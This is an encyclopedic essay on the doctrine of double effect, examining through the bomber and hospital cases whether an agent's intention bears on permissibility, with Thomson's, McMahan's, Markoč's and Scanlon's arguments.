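# Whether an agent's intention can affect what the agent may do

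## Double effect, intention and permissibility

The doctrine of double effect is a principle in moral philosophy about acts with both good and bad results. It holds that a person may sometimes cause a serious harm, even a death, as a side effect of pursuing a good end, although it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose, whether for its own sake or as a means. Catholic theologians developed the principle, and secular philosophers adopted it. They use it mostly to explain common judgments about war and medicine, for instance that an army may bomb a weapons factory knowing that some people nearby will die, but may not bomb those people to frighten the rest of the country.

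If the doctrine of double effect is right, whether an act is permissible can depend on what the agent intends. Judith Jarvis Thomson, T. M. Scanlon and many other philosophers deny this. They hold that an intention shows something about the agent, or about what the act means to others, and may be grounds for blame, but that whether the act is permissible is a separate question.

It is hard to say how many philosophers stand on each side. Jeff McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, judged that the critics had "probably" reduced double effect to a minority position among moral philosophers, whereas forty years earlier most had agreed that intention matters to permissibility. McMahan himself defends the relevance of intention, so this estimate did not favor his own side. But it is now seventeen years old, and he based it on an impression rather than a survey. As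 an editor of the journal *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, he had reviewed submissions by junior philosophers who dismissed the doctrine in a footnote. Anton Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, a dissertation on the critics' side, lists some of the philosophers who have written for and against the relevance of intention. Each list has twenty names, and two names appear in both.

### The conditions

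The most cited modern statement comes from Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949). A person may perform an act that he or she expects to have a good effect and a bad one, provided that four conditions hold at the same time:

1. The act is in itself good, or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
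4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century, in *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. He concluded that a man may use the force he needs to save his own life, even if the attacker dies as a result. Mangan takes this to be the first statement of the principle, disagreeing with Vicente Alonso, who held in a 1937 dissertation that Aquinas allowed willing the attacker's death as a means and forbade it only as an ultimate end.

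As worded, the four conditions are sufficient for an act to be permissible, but they leave open whether an act that fails one of them is wrong. Markoč points out that the doctrine's defenders have generally taken it to mean that such an act is wrong. The dispute over intention presupposes this stronger reading, because a doctrine that only identified permissible acts could not be used to condemn anyone for what they intended.

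The first condition makes little difference for most people today. Markoč concludes that it can only refer to kinds of act that are wrong whatever the consequences, and that anyone who does not believe in such kinds may as well drop it. The condition cannot mean that there is no reason against the act, since there is always some reason against an act that will kill a bystander. It also cannot mean that the act is permissible in the circumstances, because the other three conditions would then be redundant.

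The fourth condition is important and often forgotten. A harm is never excused merely because it was unintended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of a physician who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The physician may well have aimed only to relieve the pain, but the treatment is still indefensible. Many writers also add a duty to keep the harm small. Michael Walzer, in his 1977 work on the ethics of war, argued that people who foresee harming others must accept extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to harm fewer people.

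The doctrine permits some intended harm. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save the patient's life causes a serious injury as a means, and hardly anyone thinks the surgeon acts wrongly.

Defenders differ over how strict the doctrine is. In its Catholic form, the prohibition on intentionally killing the innocent is absolute. Melissa Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, defends such a version, arguing that absolute prohibitions should cover only what people intend. Every choice neglects or damages some good (a scholar who stays in to finish a paper lets down the friends who invited her to dinner), so nobody could obey an absolute rule against all such damage, but anyone can refrain from aiming at it. In the more moderate, secular form, what justifies causing a harm as a side effect may not justify causing the same harm as a means. Thomson's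 and Scanlon's criticism applies to both forms, because both give intention some weight of its own.

### Two bombers

This literature repeatedly uses the example of two pilots. In loose tellings, one attacks a factory and the other a residential district, so many differences besides intention could explain why readers approve of the first and condemn the second. Uwe Steinhoff, one of the critics Moschella answers, thinks such differences do explain these reactions. He says that when the cases differ only in intention, he sees no difference in permissibility.

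McMahan therefore sets up the case more carefully. Both pilots are fighting in a just war. They make the same movements and bomb the same kind of target, a military facility with a children's hospital beside it. In each case, the bombing destroys both buildings and kills the same children, and the war ends in the same victory. The tactical bomber (some writers call him the strategic bomber) wants to destroy the facility to give his side a decisive advantage. He knows that the children will die, but their deaths do not contribute to his plan. The terror bomber hits the facility only because that is the best way to cause an explosion big enough to demolish the hospital. He wants the children to die so that their deaths will intimidate the enemy and force its government to surrender.

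According to double effect, the tactical bomber may drop his bombs if the deaths are proportionate to the military gain, but the terror bomber may not. Thomson claims that the intention an agent would act with has no bearing on whether the agent may act. If this claim, here called the *irrelevance thesis*, is right, then either both pilots may drop their bombs or neither may.

The set-up has to be artificial to isolate the pilot's intention. In an ordinary war, as Markoč notes, a pilot who wanted civilians dead would probably kill more of them, and the higher death toll would be reason enough to condemn him. Real raids also bring in other considerations. Anyone who judges the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941, for example, is also judging the Nazi regime that ordered it.

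### Intention, foresight and motive

In this debate, an intention is what an agent aims at, either as an end or as a means to that end. This is narrower than what the agent does knowingly. Markoč gives the example of someone who goes for a run. He intends to run and foresees that he will get tired, but the tiredness is a side effect he does not intend, because his plan would not have failed if he had come home fresh. Fine weather may have been his motive for going out, but he cannot have intended it, because the weather does not depend on him.

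The line between intention and foresight is harder to draw with harms. Under one popular test, an agent intends an effect only if the plan would have failed without it. This seems to imply that the terror bomber does not intend the children's deaths, since he would presumably be content if they miraculously survived and the enemy surrendered anyway. Markoč answers that this depends on the bomber's plan. If a pilot plans to kill the children, his plan fails if they live, even if he wins the war. Another pilot may plan only to bomb them, without caring whether they live, and his plan can succeed even if they survive. McMahan stipulates that his terror bomber is of the first kind.

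On Moschella's narrow account, a person intends only the end and the means that the person takes to be necessary in the plan, and not any other effect, however certain. So a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades intends to absorb the blast with his body but does not intend to die. That sounds right about the soldier, but by the same reasoning a man who shoots someone in the head could claim that he intended only to put a bullet through it. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and it is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to apply double effect. Thomson and Scanlon raise a separate difficulty, because even a perfect account of what people intend would leave open whether their intentions affect what they may do.

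Motives can also differ from intentions in cases of harm. Suppose two doctors each give a lethal drug to a terminally ill patient who has asked for it, one out of concern that the patient should die with dignity and the other out of hatred. Both doctors may intend the same thing. Aquinas used this distinction when he allowed soldiers and officers of the law to intend to kill for the public good, but added that even they sin if "moved by private animosity". Markoč complains that several writers, including Scanlon, treat a person's intention and the reasons that move the person as the same thing, so some of the arguments about "intention" are really about reasons for acting.

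### What "permissible" means

A permissible act is one that morality does not forbid. On a common account, which Markoč adopts as one of several, an act is impermissible when the moral reasons against it are decisive. Calling an act permissible is a judgment about an act open to someone, and it differs from saying that the person is blameless or that the act shows good character. In ordinary speech, though, "wrong" can mean impermissible, blameworthy or showing bad character.

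In two of Markoč's cases, the judgment of the act differs from the judgment of the agent. In the first, a doctor believes, with good reason, that a treatment will help patients, but it unexpectedly kills them. Given what the treatment does, the doctor ought not to have used it, but has a complete excuse. In the second, a man sticks pins into a voodoo doll of someone he hates, believing that this will kill them. He harms nobody and does nothing impermissible, but he is still to blame, and there is clearly something wrong with his character.

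The doctor's case also shows that "permissible" needs a standard. The Philosophers' Magazine's *not knowing everything that matters* sets out the philosopher Derek Parfit's definitions. An act is wrong relative to the facts if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong relative to the agent's beliefs if it would be wrong were those beliefs true, and wrong relative to the evidence if it would be wrong were the things the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe true. The doctor therefore acts wrongly relative to the facts but permissibly relative to the evidence. The man with the pins does nothing wrong relative to the facts or the evidence, but relative to his own beliefs he is committing murder. Only the standards of evidence and belief are of much use to someone deciding what to do, since nobody can act on facts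 they cannot know.

The standard of belief does not bring in intention, although beliefs and intentions are both states of mind. The two bombers can have the same evidence and exactly the same beliefs about what the bombs will do, down to the number of children in the hospital. They still differ in what they are trying to bring about, whichever standard one picks.

### The question in dispute

Nobody in the debate claims that intention never makes a difference. McMahan says all sides would agree that if a woman has promised to do something only with a certain intention, whether she may do it depends on her intention. An intention to kill may also be a sign that a murder is likely. In such cases the intention matters because of the promise or the danger, so its relevance is *derivative*. A consideration has *non-derivative* relevance when it matters in its own right, without further explanation,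 as pleasure and pain do for a utilitarian who thinks that nothing else matters except through them. Properly stated, the irrelevance thesis is that intention has no non-derivative relevance. This is also why McMahan's bombers have to be so alike. Neither has made a promise, and both are equally dangerous to the children, so if only one of them acts wrongly, his intention itself must make the difference.

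McMahan observes that most people have assumed a bad intention could make an otherwise permissible act wrong, but few have ever thought a good intention could make a wrong act permissible. Markoč finds this asymmetry intuitive but sees no reason why it must hold.

Philosophers have traditionally used intention to distinguish terrorism from a just war that also kills innocent people. McMahan argues that those who deny that intention affects permissibility must become pacifists, embrace terrorism, or find another way to draw the distinction. He thinks that if they cannot find one, they lose the argument by their own standards, because most of them also rely on common moral intuitions. Markoč rejects this demand, saying that any good reasons to think intention is irrelevant remain good even if nobody knows what to put in its place.

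One question is whether an agent's aiming at a harm can count in its own right against an act that would be permissible if done with an innocent aim, and count heavily enough to make it wrong. A second is whether the agent can take this into account while deciding what to do. Thomson's best-known argument goes from the second question to the first. She argues that it would be absurd for a pilot to find out whether he may drop his bombs by examining his intentions, so his intentions cannot affect whether he may drop them. Markoč agrees with Thomson that intentions never count in their own right, but he finds this argument unsound, along with three other standard arguments for the same conclusion.

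## The objection that a decision cannot turn on looking inward

### The pilot who asks for advice

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, imagines a pilot whose country is at war with a villainous enemy. His superiors have ordered him to bomb a town that has a munitions factory and a children's hospital. He asks us whether he may, and we tell him that it depends on what he would intend. He may drop the bombs if he would be aiming to destroy the factory and merely foreseeing that the children will die. He may not if he would be aiming to kill the children to terrorize the enemy into making peace, and merely foreseeing the loss of the factory. "What a queer performance this would be!" Thomson writes. She asks whether anyone can really think that the pilot should decide by "looking inward" for the intention he would be acting on.

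The *looking-inward objection* rests on the thought that someone deciding whether an act is permissible should attend to the act and its consequences, not to the intentions of the person doing it. Richard Holton, who uses the idea of a moral resolution to clarify double effect, calls this thought "initially compelling". The pilot asked about a factory and a hospital, but his advisers answered with a question about him. As McMahan reads Thomson, the reasons for and against bombing are facts about the world that do not depend on the pilot's state of mind, and the balance of those reasons settles whether he may bomb.

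### From fault to intention

Thomson applies the irrelevance thesis to every person and every act. She thinks it is true because of a wider thesis, that whether a person may do something does not depend on whether they would be at fault in doing it.

Her reason is that fault and wrongdoing can each occur without the other, as in Markoč's cases of the excused doctor and the man with the voodoo doll. In her own example, a man gives his dying wife what he believes is poison, but it is the only cure. He is gravely at fault, although what he does is permissible. She holds that an intention matters morally only because acting on it would put the agent at fault. So if fault does not affect whether an act is permissible, intention does not either.

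Thomson believes that people give fault too much weight in other areas too, including self-defense, the main subject of her article. Suppose a villain drugs a truck driver, who goes temporarily crazy and tries to run you down. She holds that you may blow up the truck if nothing else will save your life, just as you could if the driver were attacking you out of hatred. She suspects that people who tie permissibility to fault may be thinking of morality as only a set of instructions for being virtuous.

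The derivation has two weaknesses. A person can be at fault without doing wrong, and can do wrong without being at fault, so fault does not settle whether an act is permissible, but it could still bear on it. Similarly, people sometimes break promises permissibly, and they often do wrong without breaking any promise, but nobody infers that promises have no bearing on what we may do. The step from fault to intention is also disputed. Defenders of double effect think that intentions matter to both blame and permissibility, and Markoč objects that saying they matter only to blame assumes the point in dispute. The argument therefore depends mostly on the pilot example.

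Thomson allows that double effect would survive as a doctrine about fault, and thinks some remarks by Elizabeth Anscombe could be read that way. Cavanaugh (2016), in *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect*, credits Anscombe with introducing double effect into contemporary English-language philosophy in 1958 and reads her as making a claim about acts.

The irrelevance thesis also does not commit Thomson to approving of terror bombing. She is attracted to the view that terror bombing is mostly, perhaps always, wrong because it is unnecessary for any acceptable purpose in war. Tactical bombing is also wrong when it is unnecessary, so on this view the two do not differ in principle.

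### Bennett and the hospital official

Thomson notes that Jonathan Bennett had already pointed to the same oddity in *Morality and Consequences*, lectures published in 1981. Bennett distinguishes first-order morality, which guides people who are deciding what to do, from second-order morality, which guides judgments about what people have done. How much he blames someone depends partly on that person's intentions, and he treats his own past intentions the same way when he judges himself. But he thinks nobody needs the concept of their own future intentions to decide what to do. He learns from morality what he may do and what would be a good reason for doing it, and in that way "it guides my intentions without speaking to me about them." Scanlon later drew a similar line in *Intention and Permissibility* between using a principle to guide action and using it to appraise how someone decided.

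Bennett's conclusion is more limited than Thomson's. He thinks the means-end part of double effect is best understood as a rule against producing good by means of bad. This rule refers to causes and effects but not to intentions. The judgment that intending a harm is worse than foreseeing it would then help justify the rule without being part of it.

Thomson thinks that a doctrine about causal order has "no future at all", and an example later in her article suggests why. A pilot bombs a place that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and the enemy sues for peace because of the children's deaths, not the loss of the factory. The good result came about by means of the bad one, but she finds it hard to believe that this shows the pilot did anything impermissible. If she is right, anyone who wants to condemn the terror bomber but acquit a pilot who wins this way by accident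 will have to mention what each was aiming at.

Thomson (1999) gives a hospital example in *Physician-Assisted Suicide*, which attacks two moral arguments against legalizing that practice. A patient near death is in terrible pain that only a lethal dose of morphine will relieve, and he asks for the injection. His doctor asks a hospital official whether the law permits it. The official replies that he cannot tell until he knows what the doctor would intend. Thomson calls this reply absurd because the answer should depend on the patient's condition and wishes, and she thinks the same about moral permissibility.

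### The argument in steps

None of these passages lists premises, but the argument needs something like the following:

1. If double effect is right, whether the pilot may drop the bombs depends on the intention he would drop them with.
2. If it depends on that intention, the pilot ought to find out what his intention would be in order to decide whether he may drop them.
3. It would be odd for him to decide in this way.
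4. If it would be odd for him to decide in this way, then it is not the case that he ought to.
5. So whether the pilot may drop the bombs does not depend on his intention, and double effect is wrong.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and philosophers have denied each of the four.

FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, denies premise 1. He thinks Thomson and others have misunderstood how intention enters the doctrine of double effect. He uses the distinction between a type of act and a token (one particular performance of it) to restate the doctrine so that permissibility does not depend on facts about a particular agent's character. Ralph Wedgwood, another defender of the doctrine, would have the advisers tell the pilot that he may drop the bombs, but not with the intention of killing the children. They could say this without knowing what he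 would intend. The reply assumes that the pilot can act on the better intention, and whether he can is a large question in itself.

### Whether the intention comes first

McMahan disputes premise 2. A person who wants to act permissibly will not usually have a settled intention until she has worked out whether the act is permissible, because her conclusion will affect what she intends. So a defender of double effect can say that permissibility depends on intention without telling anyone to begin by inspecting theirs. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a philosopher who has defended double effect against Scanlon's criticisms, makes the related point that someone who consults her future intention as if it were already fixed treats it as a constraint on her decision, when it is one of the things she is deciding.

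This seems right about a pilot who has just received his orders and has not yet made a plan, but it is less convincing as a general claim. Markoč says he often concludes that an act would be permissible, or even admirable, and still asks himself whether he would be doing it only for selfish reasons. He may know that giving half his salary to Oxfam would be generous and also know that he would do it to boast to his friends.

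McMahan recognizes that some people ask for advice with their minds already made up. The terror bomber, for example, already has his reason for dropping the bombs and may want to know whether he is permitted to drop them for that reason. McMahan says he is not. Thomson would agree that terrorizing the enemy cannot justify killing children, so in acting for that reason the bomber would be going against reasons that Thomson herself accepts.

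But this does not show that the act is impermissible. If the tactical bomber may drop his bombs, the military gain is a reason that justifies dropping them, and that reason exists whether or not the terror bomber cares about it. People often do what they have good reason to do from a bad motive. A man who repays a debt only to show off his money has still done what he ought to do. McMahan needs a further claim, which he borrows from Warren Quinn: people have a stronger right against harms that others intend than against harms that others merely foresee. If that is true, the terror bomber acts wrongly whichever comes first in his deliberation.

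### Where the oddness comes from

McMahan also denies premise 3, at least as a report of what people find odd. He says that for most of recorded history people have seen nothing odd in giving such advice. Markoč agrees that the practice is common, and adds that it would not matter much if it were rare, since people might have reason to do something nobody has ever done.

Lippert-Rasmussen accepts that the advice sounds odd but rejects premise 4, because he thinks the oddness has other sources. One is that the advisers treat the pilot's intention as out of his hands. Another is that many people lean towards actualism, the view that what someone ought to do depends on what he would in fact do later. An actualist expects a plain yes or no, because there is a fact about which intention the pilot would act on, so "yes if you intend this, no if you intend that" sounds like the wrong kind of answer.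 Lippert-Rasmussen also finds nothing odd in considering someone's intentions after the event, or in a third party privately considering what someone ought to do in light of that person's intentions. If the advice sounded odd because intention is irrelevant, these cases should seem odd too.

Markoč is not persuaded about actualism. It is unclear how many people hold the view, and an adviser who holds it but does not know the pilot's intention would have to give a conditional answer anyway. If the adviser did know that the pilot would act on the bad intention, and thought that intentions matter, he would have to tell the pilot not to drop the bombs at all, which sounds no better.

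Markoč accepts the irrelevance thesis, but his explanation of why the advice to look inward seems odd does more to weaken the objection. He finds nothing impossible or confused in examining one's intentions. "Looking inward" is only a metaphor for ordinary self-examination, and someone who notices that he is about to give to charity out of vanity can often drop the vanity and still give. Markoč believes the advice strikes most people as odd because they think intentions matter little, or not at all, compared with a war or a patient's agony. If so, the objection assumes what it was supposed to prove, and it gives people who think intentions do matter no new reason to change their minds.

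Markoč tests this explanation on other cases. It does not sound odd to tell an employer that he may fire a worker for incompetence but not for refusing to sleep with him. Markoč thinks this is because of what normally comes with the second intention, such as the likelihood that the employer will do it again. To remove these factors, he supposes that the worker really is incompetent, that firing her shuts nobody out of important social goods, that the employer is no more likely to behave this way in future, and that she will never learn why she was fired. Under these conditions, Markoč says, it is odd again to make the decision depend on the employer's intention.

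Liao (2012), in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility*, argues that the examples Thomson and others use against the relevance of intention contain confounding factors, and that cases without those factors show that intentions can be relevant. The agent's job is one possible confounder. The pilot is under orders and the doctor works under hospital rules. Asking them to examine their intentions may sound odd only because they already have demanding duties and their superiors bear much of the responsibility. Markoč considers versions in which a skilled thug drops the bombs and an enemy of the patient is at the bedside with the drug. The advice still sounds odd, but now because neither man has any right to do these things. Markoč reports that it sounds odd even without the war and the hospital rules.

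These are one philosopher's reactions, and other people's may differ, but the charge of circularity does not depend on them. The woman in McMahan's example, who made a promise about her intention, has to ask herself before acting what that intention would be, and there is nothing odd about that. A pilot who believes the raid is permissible but wants to avoid blame also has a reason to examine himself. Looking inward is an absurd way to reach a decision only when what one finds has no bearing on the question, and the two sides disagree about whether the pilot's intention has any bearing on it.

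The pilot's story is still some evidence against a doctrine that makes intention decisive, if people who hear the advice feel that his intention is trivial next to the outcome of the war. But that is an intuition about a case, with the same standing as the opposite intuition that the terror bomber may not drop his bombs, and Thomson's question gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

The objection also applies only to views that give intention a great deal of weight. Markoč mentions the suggestion that the oddness may disappear when the stakes are low and there is otherwise as much reason to act as not to. Thomson leaves room for something similar about an attacker's fault. She says it is irrelevant when the attacker will otherwise take your life, but might matter if he will otherwise take only your left foot.

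### The only doctor available

Thomson's article on physician-assisted suicide contains a better argument, which does not depend on how a piece of advice sounds. Thomson supposes that the only doctor who can reach the patient either would inject the drug in order to kill him or cannot get clear enough about her intentions to conclude that she would only be relieving his pain. Double effect then implies that the doctor may not proceed and the patient must go on suffering, and Thomson replies, "That cannot be right." Even if the doctor wants him dead out of revenge, Thomson argues, that reflects badly on her but has no bearing on whether she may give him what he desperately wants.

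Cavanaugh answers both versions. The doctor who is unsure of herself knows that she would be trying to relieve pain. She doubts only whether she would also be trying to kill, and she cannot establish this either way. Since nobody else can help, he thinks that a defender of double effect could advise her to give the drug. That advice is sensible, but it softens the doctrine. Cavanaugh grants that an agent who cannot reasonably rule out a homicidal intention should normally refrain, and part of his case for an exception is that the patient has no other doctor. Thomson thought that this kind of fact should settle the matter from the start.

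Cavanaugh is much stricter about the vengeful doctor. She wrongs her patient if she injects, because she would be killing him out of malice, but also if she does not, because she owes him relief. Cavanaugh accepts this result and calls it a moral dilemma of her own making. He compares her to a man in Aquinas who is obliged to give alms but would give only out of vainglory, and who therefore does wrong whether he gives or not.

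Thomson denies that there are any moral dilemmas. She holds that if I have only one banana, it cannot be true both that I ought to give it to one person and that I ought to give it to another. One might add that the doctor cannot be obliged to act from a motive she cannot make herself have. Cavanaugh replies that the doctor could have avoided becoming vengeful earlier, and that her obligation dates from that time. Moschella complains that many criticisms of double effect isolate it from the moral theory it belongs to. This objection may be one of them, since people who already believe in self-made dilemmas will find the verdict less strange.

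Cavanaugh also disputes that an agent's fault can be separated from the permissibility of the act. He argues that a bad dancer dances badly, and an agent is someone who performs acts, so a grave defect in the agent should mean a grave defect in the act. He concludes that Thomson cannot call the doctor bad and her act permissible. But the man who sticks pins into a voodoo doll also has a grave defect, and what he does is harmless. Likewise, the doctor's hatred does not make the drug less effective against the pain.

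The dilemma doesn't help the patient, who is asking for the drug and needs a decision. Cavanaugh mentions in a note that Aquinas saw a way out, since a person in this position can dismiss the bad intention. If the doctor can do that, she can relieve the pain without doing wrong. If she cannot, defenders of double effect must say that she would act wrongly by giving a dying man the relief he is begging for, a conclusion Thomson refused to accept.

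## Scanlon's distinction between deciding and assessing

Scanlon agrees with Thomson that, in the cases of the doctor and the pilot, it is implausible that an agent's intention could settle whether an act is permissible. Many people have still found the idea convincing in other cases. Thomson's explanation is that they confuse whether an act is permissible with whether the person who does it is bad. Scanlon thinks this is partly right but does not explain enough. Someone's ultimate ends plainly reflect on that person, and so does what the person will put up with in pursuing them. It is less clear, as Bennett had pointed out, that harming people as a means reflects worse on someone than accepting the same harm as a side effect. The vengeful doctor seems bad because revenge is her ultimate end. So confusing bad acts with bad people would not explain why anyone draws double effect's line between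 chosen means and foreseen side effects.

Scanlon therefore looks for a narrower mistake, a confusion between the two uses of moral principles that he distinguished in 2000. In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) calls them the *deliberative use* and the *critical use*. In deliberative use, a principle identifies the features of an act and its circumstances that count for or against doing it. In critical use, it is a standard for judging whether the agent noticed those features and gave them the right weight. In *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, Cavanaugh (2014) notes that this criticism is narrower than Thomson's judgment of the person, because it concerns the quality of one decision and not the agent's whole character. In *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, Lillehammer (2010) explains that the critical question depends on a prior answer to the deliberative one, because nobody can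 say whether an agent weighed the reasons properly without knowing what the reasons were.

### Principles and their exceptions

Scanlon thinks that moral principles specify which considerations count as reasons for or against an act, and whether they are decisive. Principles are rarely, if ever, orders to do some things and never do others, although people often talk about them that way. Even familiar principles have exceptions, which people usually can't write down in a form that could be applied without judgment. Any statement of a principle will contain phrases like "other things equal" or "sufficiently important".

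To identify exceptions, Scanlon uses a test from his wider moral theory, contractualism, under which a principle must take a form that nobody could reasonably reject as a guide to conduct. People could reasonably reject a principle that let promisors break promises whenever they liked, because others could not then rely on a promise. They could also reject a principle that required promisors to keep every promise, because it would constrain them too much, so there must be some exceptions. To decide whether a particular cost excuses someone, we ask whether ignoring that cost would be too constraining and whether allowing it as an excuse would undermine the point of promising. Both the size of the cost and whether the promisor could have foreseen it matter.

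In his reply to Scanlon in their 2000 symposium, Jonathan Dancy devoted the first four sections mainly to this account of principles before turning to intention. He questioned Scanlon's preference for conclusive principles over *pro tanto* ones, which identify considerations that count to some degree but can be outweighed. The choice between them affects how one would argue for double effect. If principles are pro tanto, a defender can say that an intention to kill counts against an act and then weigh that against everything else. On Scanlon's account, the defender also has to explain why people could reasonably insist on a principle that gives intention any such role.

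### The broken promise

Suppose a man breaks a promise to make money, and the money is not a good enough reason to break it. We might say afterwards that he was wrong to treat his own profit as a sufficient reason. This is true, but it only describes the fault in his decision. The act itself was wrong because he had promised. This is easier to see if he asks beforehand why he shouldn't take the more profitable course. We would remind him of his promise, rather than tell him that the act would be wrong because he would be aiming at his own benefit.

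In Scanlon's second example, someone could easily save a rival from death but lets him die to be rid of the competition. This is wrong because there is a decisive reason to save the rival, and the advantage of having one fewer competitor does not count against it. It would be just as wrong to let him die out of laziness.

Defenders of double effect can accept this. They need not think that the promisor's aim made any difference, so the example shows only how easily people can mistake a description of bad reasoning for an explanation of why an act is wrong. Scanlon still has to show that people make this mistake in the cases that seem to support double effect, which requires explaining why the acts in those cases are wrong without mentioning intention.

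### The hospital cases

Scanlon begins with three hospital cases. In *Drug Shortage*, six patients will soon die of the same disease without treatment. The hospital has enough medicine to cure the five in Room B, but the patient in Room A has a more advanced case and needs the whole supply. Everyone agrees that the staff may at least give the medicine to the five. In *Transplant*, the five need organs, and the person in Room A has come in for a check-up. The staff could give him a lethal injection in place of the inoculation he expects and use his organs to save the others. Everyone agrees that this is wrong.

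*Drug/Transplant* combines the two. The person in Room A has the disease, and medicine that would save him is available. The five in Room B need organs. If the staff withhold the medicine, he will die with his organs undamaged, and the staff can use them to save the five.

Everyone Scanlon discussed this case with thought that the staff must treat the patient. But if they withheld his medicine, they would be doing the same thing to him as in Drug Shortage, where they let one patient die while five live. Calling this killing doesn't explain the difference, since nobody calls it killing in Drug Shortage. Scanlon suspects that anyone who does call it killing uses the word because they already think the act is wrong. Double effect offers a ready explanation. In Drug Shortage the death is a side effect, whereas in Drug/Transplant the staff would withhold the medicine in order to let the patient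 die. Scanlon says he found this explanation immediately appealing.

Scanlon's own explanation starts from the requirement to give people the treatment they need. Other patients' need for the same medicine can justify an exception, but the benefit others would get from the patient's death cannot. In Drug/Transplant, the five have no use for the medicine, so the staff have a decisive reason to treat the man in Room A and no good reason to refuse. It would be wrong for the same reason if a doctor withheld the medicine out of spite, without a thought for the man's organs.

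Scanlon also considers an explanation based on what patients expect from hospital staff, but it would not cover similar cases outside hospitals. Suppose a driver hears on the radio that a car carrying medicine to a dying man has stalled nearby, and she could easily restart it. She may drive past if another stalled car is carrying medicine to five people and she can reach only one of the cars in time. But she may not leave the man to die so that five people can have his organs.

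To explain why the five can't insist on an exception, Scanlon contrasts them with someone acting in self-defense, who may have to kill an attacker. The defender has a claim not to have the attacker invade his body, and recognizing this claim does little to diminish the attacker's status as a person. If people had a similar claim to a stranger's organs, everyone's body would be a resource on which all had the same initial claim. Scanlon thinks nobody could reasonably reject the idea that each person has special authority over his or her own life and body. He admits he does not have a full defense of this argument.

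### The bombers without their intentions

In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon treats the rules of war in the same way. People may sometimes use deadly force in war that morality would normally forbid, but only if they can expect it to bring some military advantage, such as destroying enemy combatants or war-making materials. They must keep the expected harm to noncombatants as small as they can while still gaining this advantage, and the harm must be proportional to the importance of the advantage.

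A raid on a munitions plant can satisfy this rule, but one that only kills civilians cannot, even if it would shorten the war. On this account, terror bombing is wrong because it lacks the justification the rule requires, and we can know this without knowing the pilot's aims.

In another of Scanlon's examples, an air force commander tells the prime minister that a planned raid will destroy a plant and kill a certain number of civilians, whose deaths will probably weaken public support for the war. According to Scanlon, the raid is permissible only if destroying the plant is enough to justify the deaths. Suppose that destroying the plant could justify fifty deaths but the raid would kill two hundred. The demoralizing effect of the deaths does not justify the other 150. If the raid would kill only forty people, it is permissible, even if the prime minister secretly cares only about demoralizing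 the public.

Since the rule does not mention intention, the verdict is the same for McMahan's two pilots. Cavanaugh considers a similar pilot, who destroys a military installation but is trying to terrorize civilians out of revenge. For Scanlon, she deserves blame but acts permissibly. The rule does condemn bombing people with no military target nearby. So Scanlon can preserve the ordinary distinction between bombing factories and bombing cities, but anyone who is sure that McMahan's terror bomber acts wrongly will have to give up that judgment to accept his view.

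Scanlon's rule does not depend on the pilot's aims, although the 2000 version requires force to be "justified by a military objective", and an objective sounds like something a person aims at. Scanlon applies the term to the destruction of the plant, whatever the pilot has in mind, and the later version refers only to what the force can be expected to achieve. A pilot can find this out by considering the target, the likely casualties and the state of the war. He has to leave the public's demoralization out of the calculation, but he can do that while still hoping for it.

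Elster (2012), in *Scanlon on Permissibility and Double Effect*, thinks that the rule does need to refer to the agent's beliefs, though not to the agent's intentions. Scanlon bases permissibility on what the agent should have known at the time. Elster objects that if permissibility is a question for someone deliberating, it should depend on what that person actually believes. He would also require the agent to believe that the act will have certain consequences and that those consequences can justify it.

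Suppose a pilot bombs an apartment block to spread terror and ignores reports on his desk of an arms depot in the cellar. Scanlon's rule might permit the raid, since the pilot should have known about the depot. Elster's version would not, which seems to be an improvement. Elster thinks double effect was pointing towards this version, even if the doctrine itself is invalid. But Elster's version does not help to condemn McMahan's terror bomber, who knows that he will destroy the facility and can see why that might justify the raid.

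### Can the rule separate terrorism from just war?

Scanlon says that civilian deaths do not become a military advantage just because they would shorten the war by undermining public morale. Cavanaugh finds this ad hoc and thinks history counts against it. Churchill and Arthur Harris, who directed the British bombing of German cities, saw the bombing mainly as a way of prosecuting the war. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids starving civilians "as a method of warfare", which suggests that armies find it useful. An army may also attack civilians to make them flee and get in the way of enemy troops. Pomona College's *Scanlon on Intentions* (2019), a set of class notes, makes a simpler version of this objection, namely that getting the enemy to surrender is surely a military advantage.

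Scanlon could reply that by "military advantage" he means damage to the enemy's forces and weapons, but roads blocked by refugees also impede those forces. McMahan reports a similar case from Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in which a bomber kills civilians to demoralize enemy soldiers, who then desert in large numbers. The desertions weaken the enemy's army as surely as destroying a munitions plant would, so the rule as written seems to permit an unusual kind of terrorism. Scanlon cannot avoid this by defining "military advantage" to exclude gains from killing civilians, because the rule was meant to determine whether such gains can justify the killing.

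McMahan's own, more fundamental objection begins with the claim that military advantage has no value in itself and matters only because it helps an army to achieve a just cause. So the just cause ultimately justifies the deaths around the munitions plant. But terror bombing may serve the same cause while killing the same number of people. If the cause justifies the deaths around the plant but not those from terror bombing, McMahan argues, the difference must be that the tactical bomber wins by morally neutral means while the terror bomber wins by terrifying innocent people.

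To test this, McMahan imagines a country that holds regular referendums on its unjust war and surrenders automatically if support falls below a threshold. A pilot he calls the "eliminationist" bomber attacks a district where nearly everyone supports the war. He kills as many civilians as the other bombers, which pushes support below the threshold and ends the war. McMahan assumes that people who merely support the war are still innocent. This raid does not work by creating terror. McMahan asks why, if an army may kill civilians in the course of taking a neutral step towards victory, the killing should become impermissible when that step is no longer needed. Most people would still condemn the raid.

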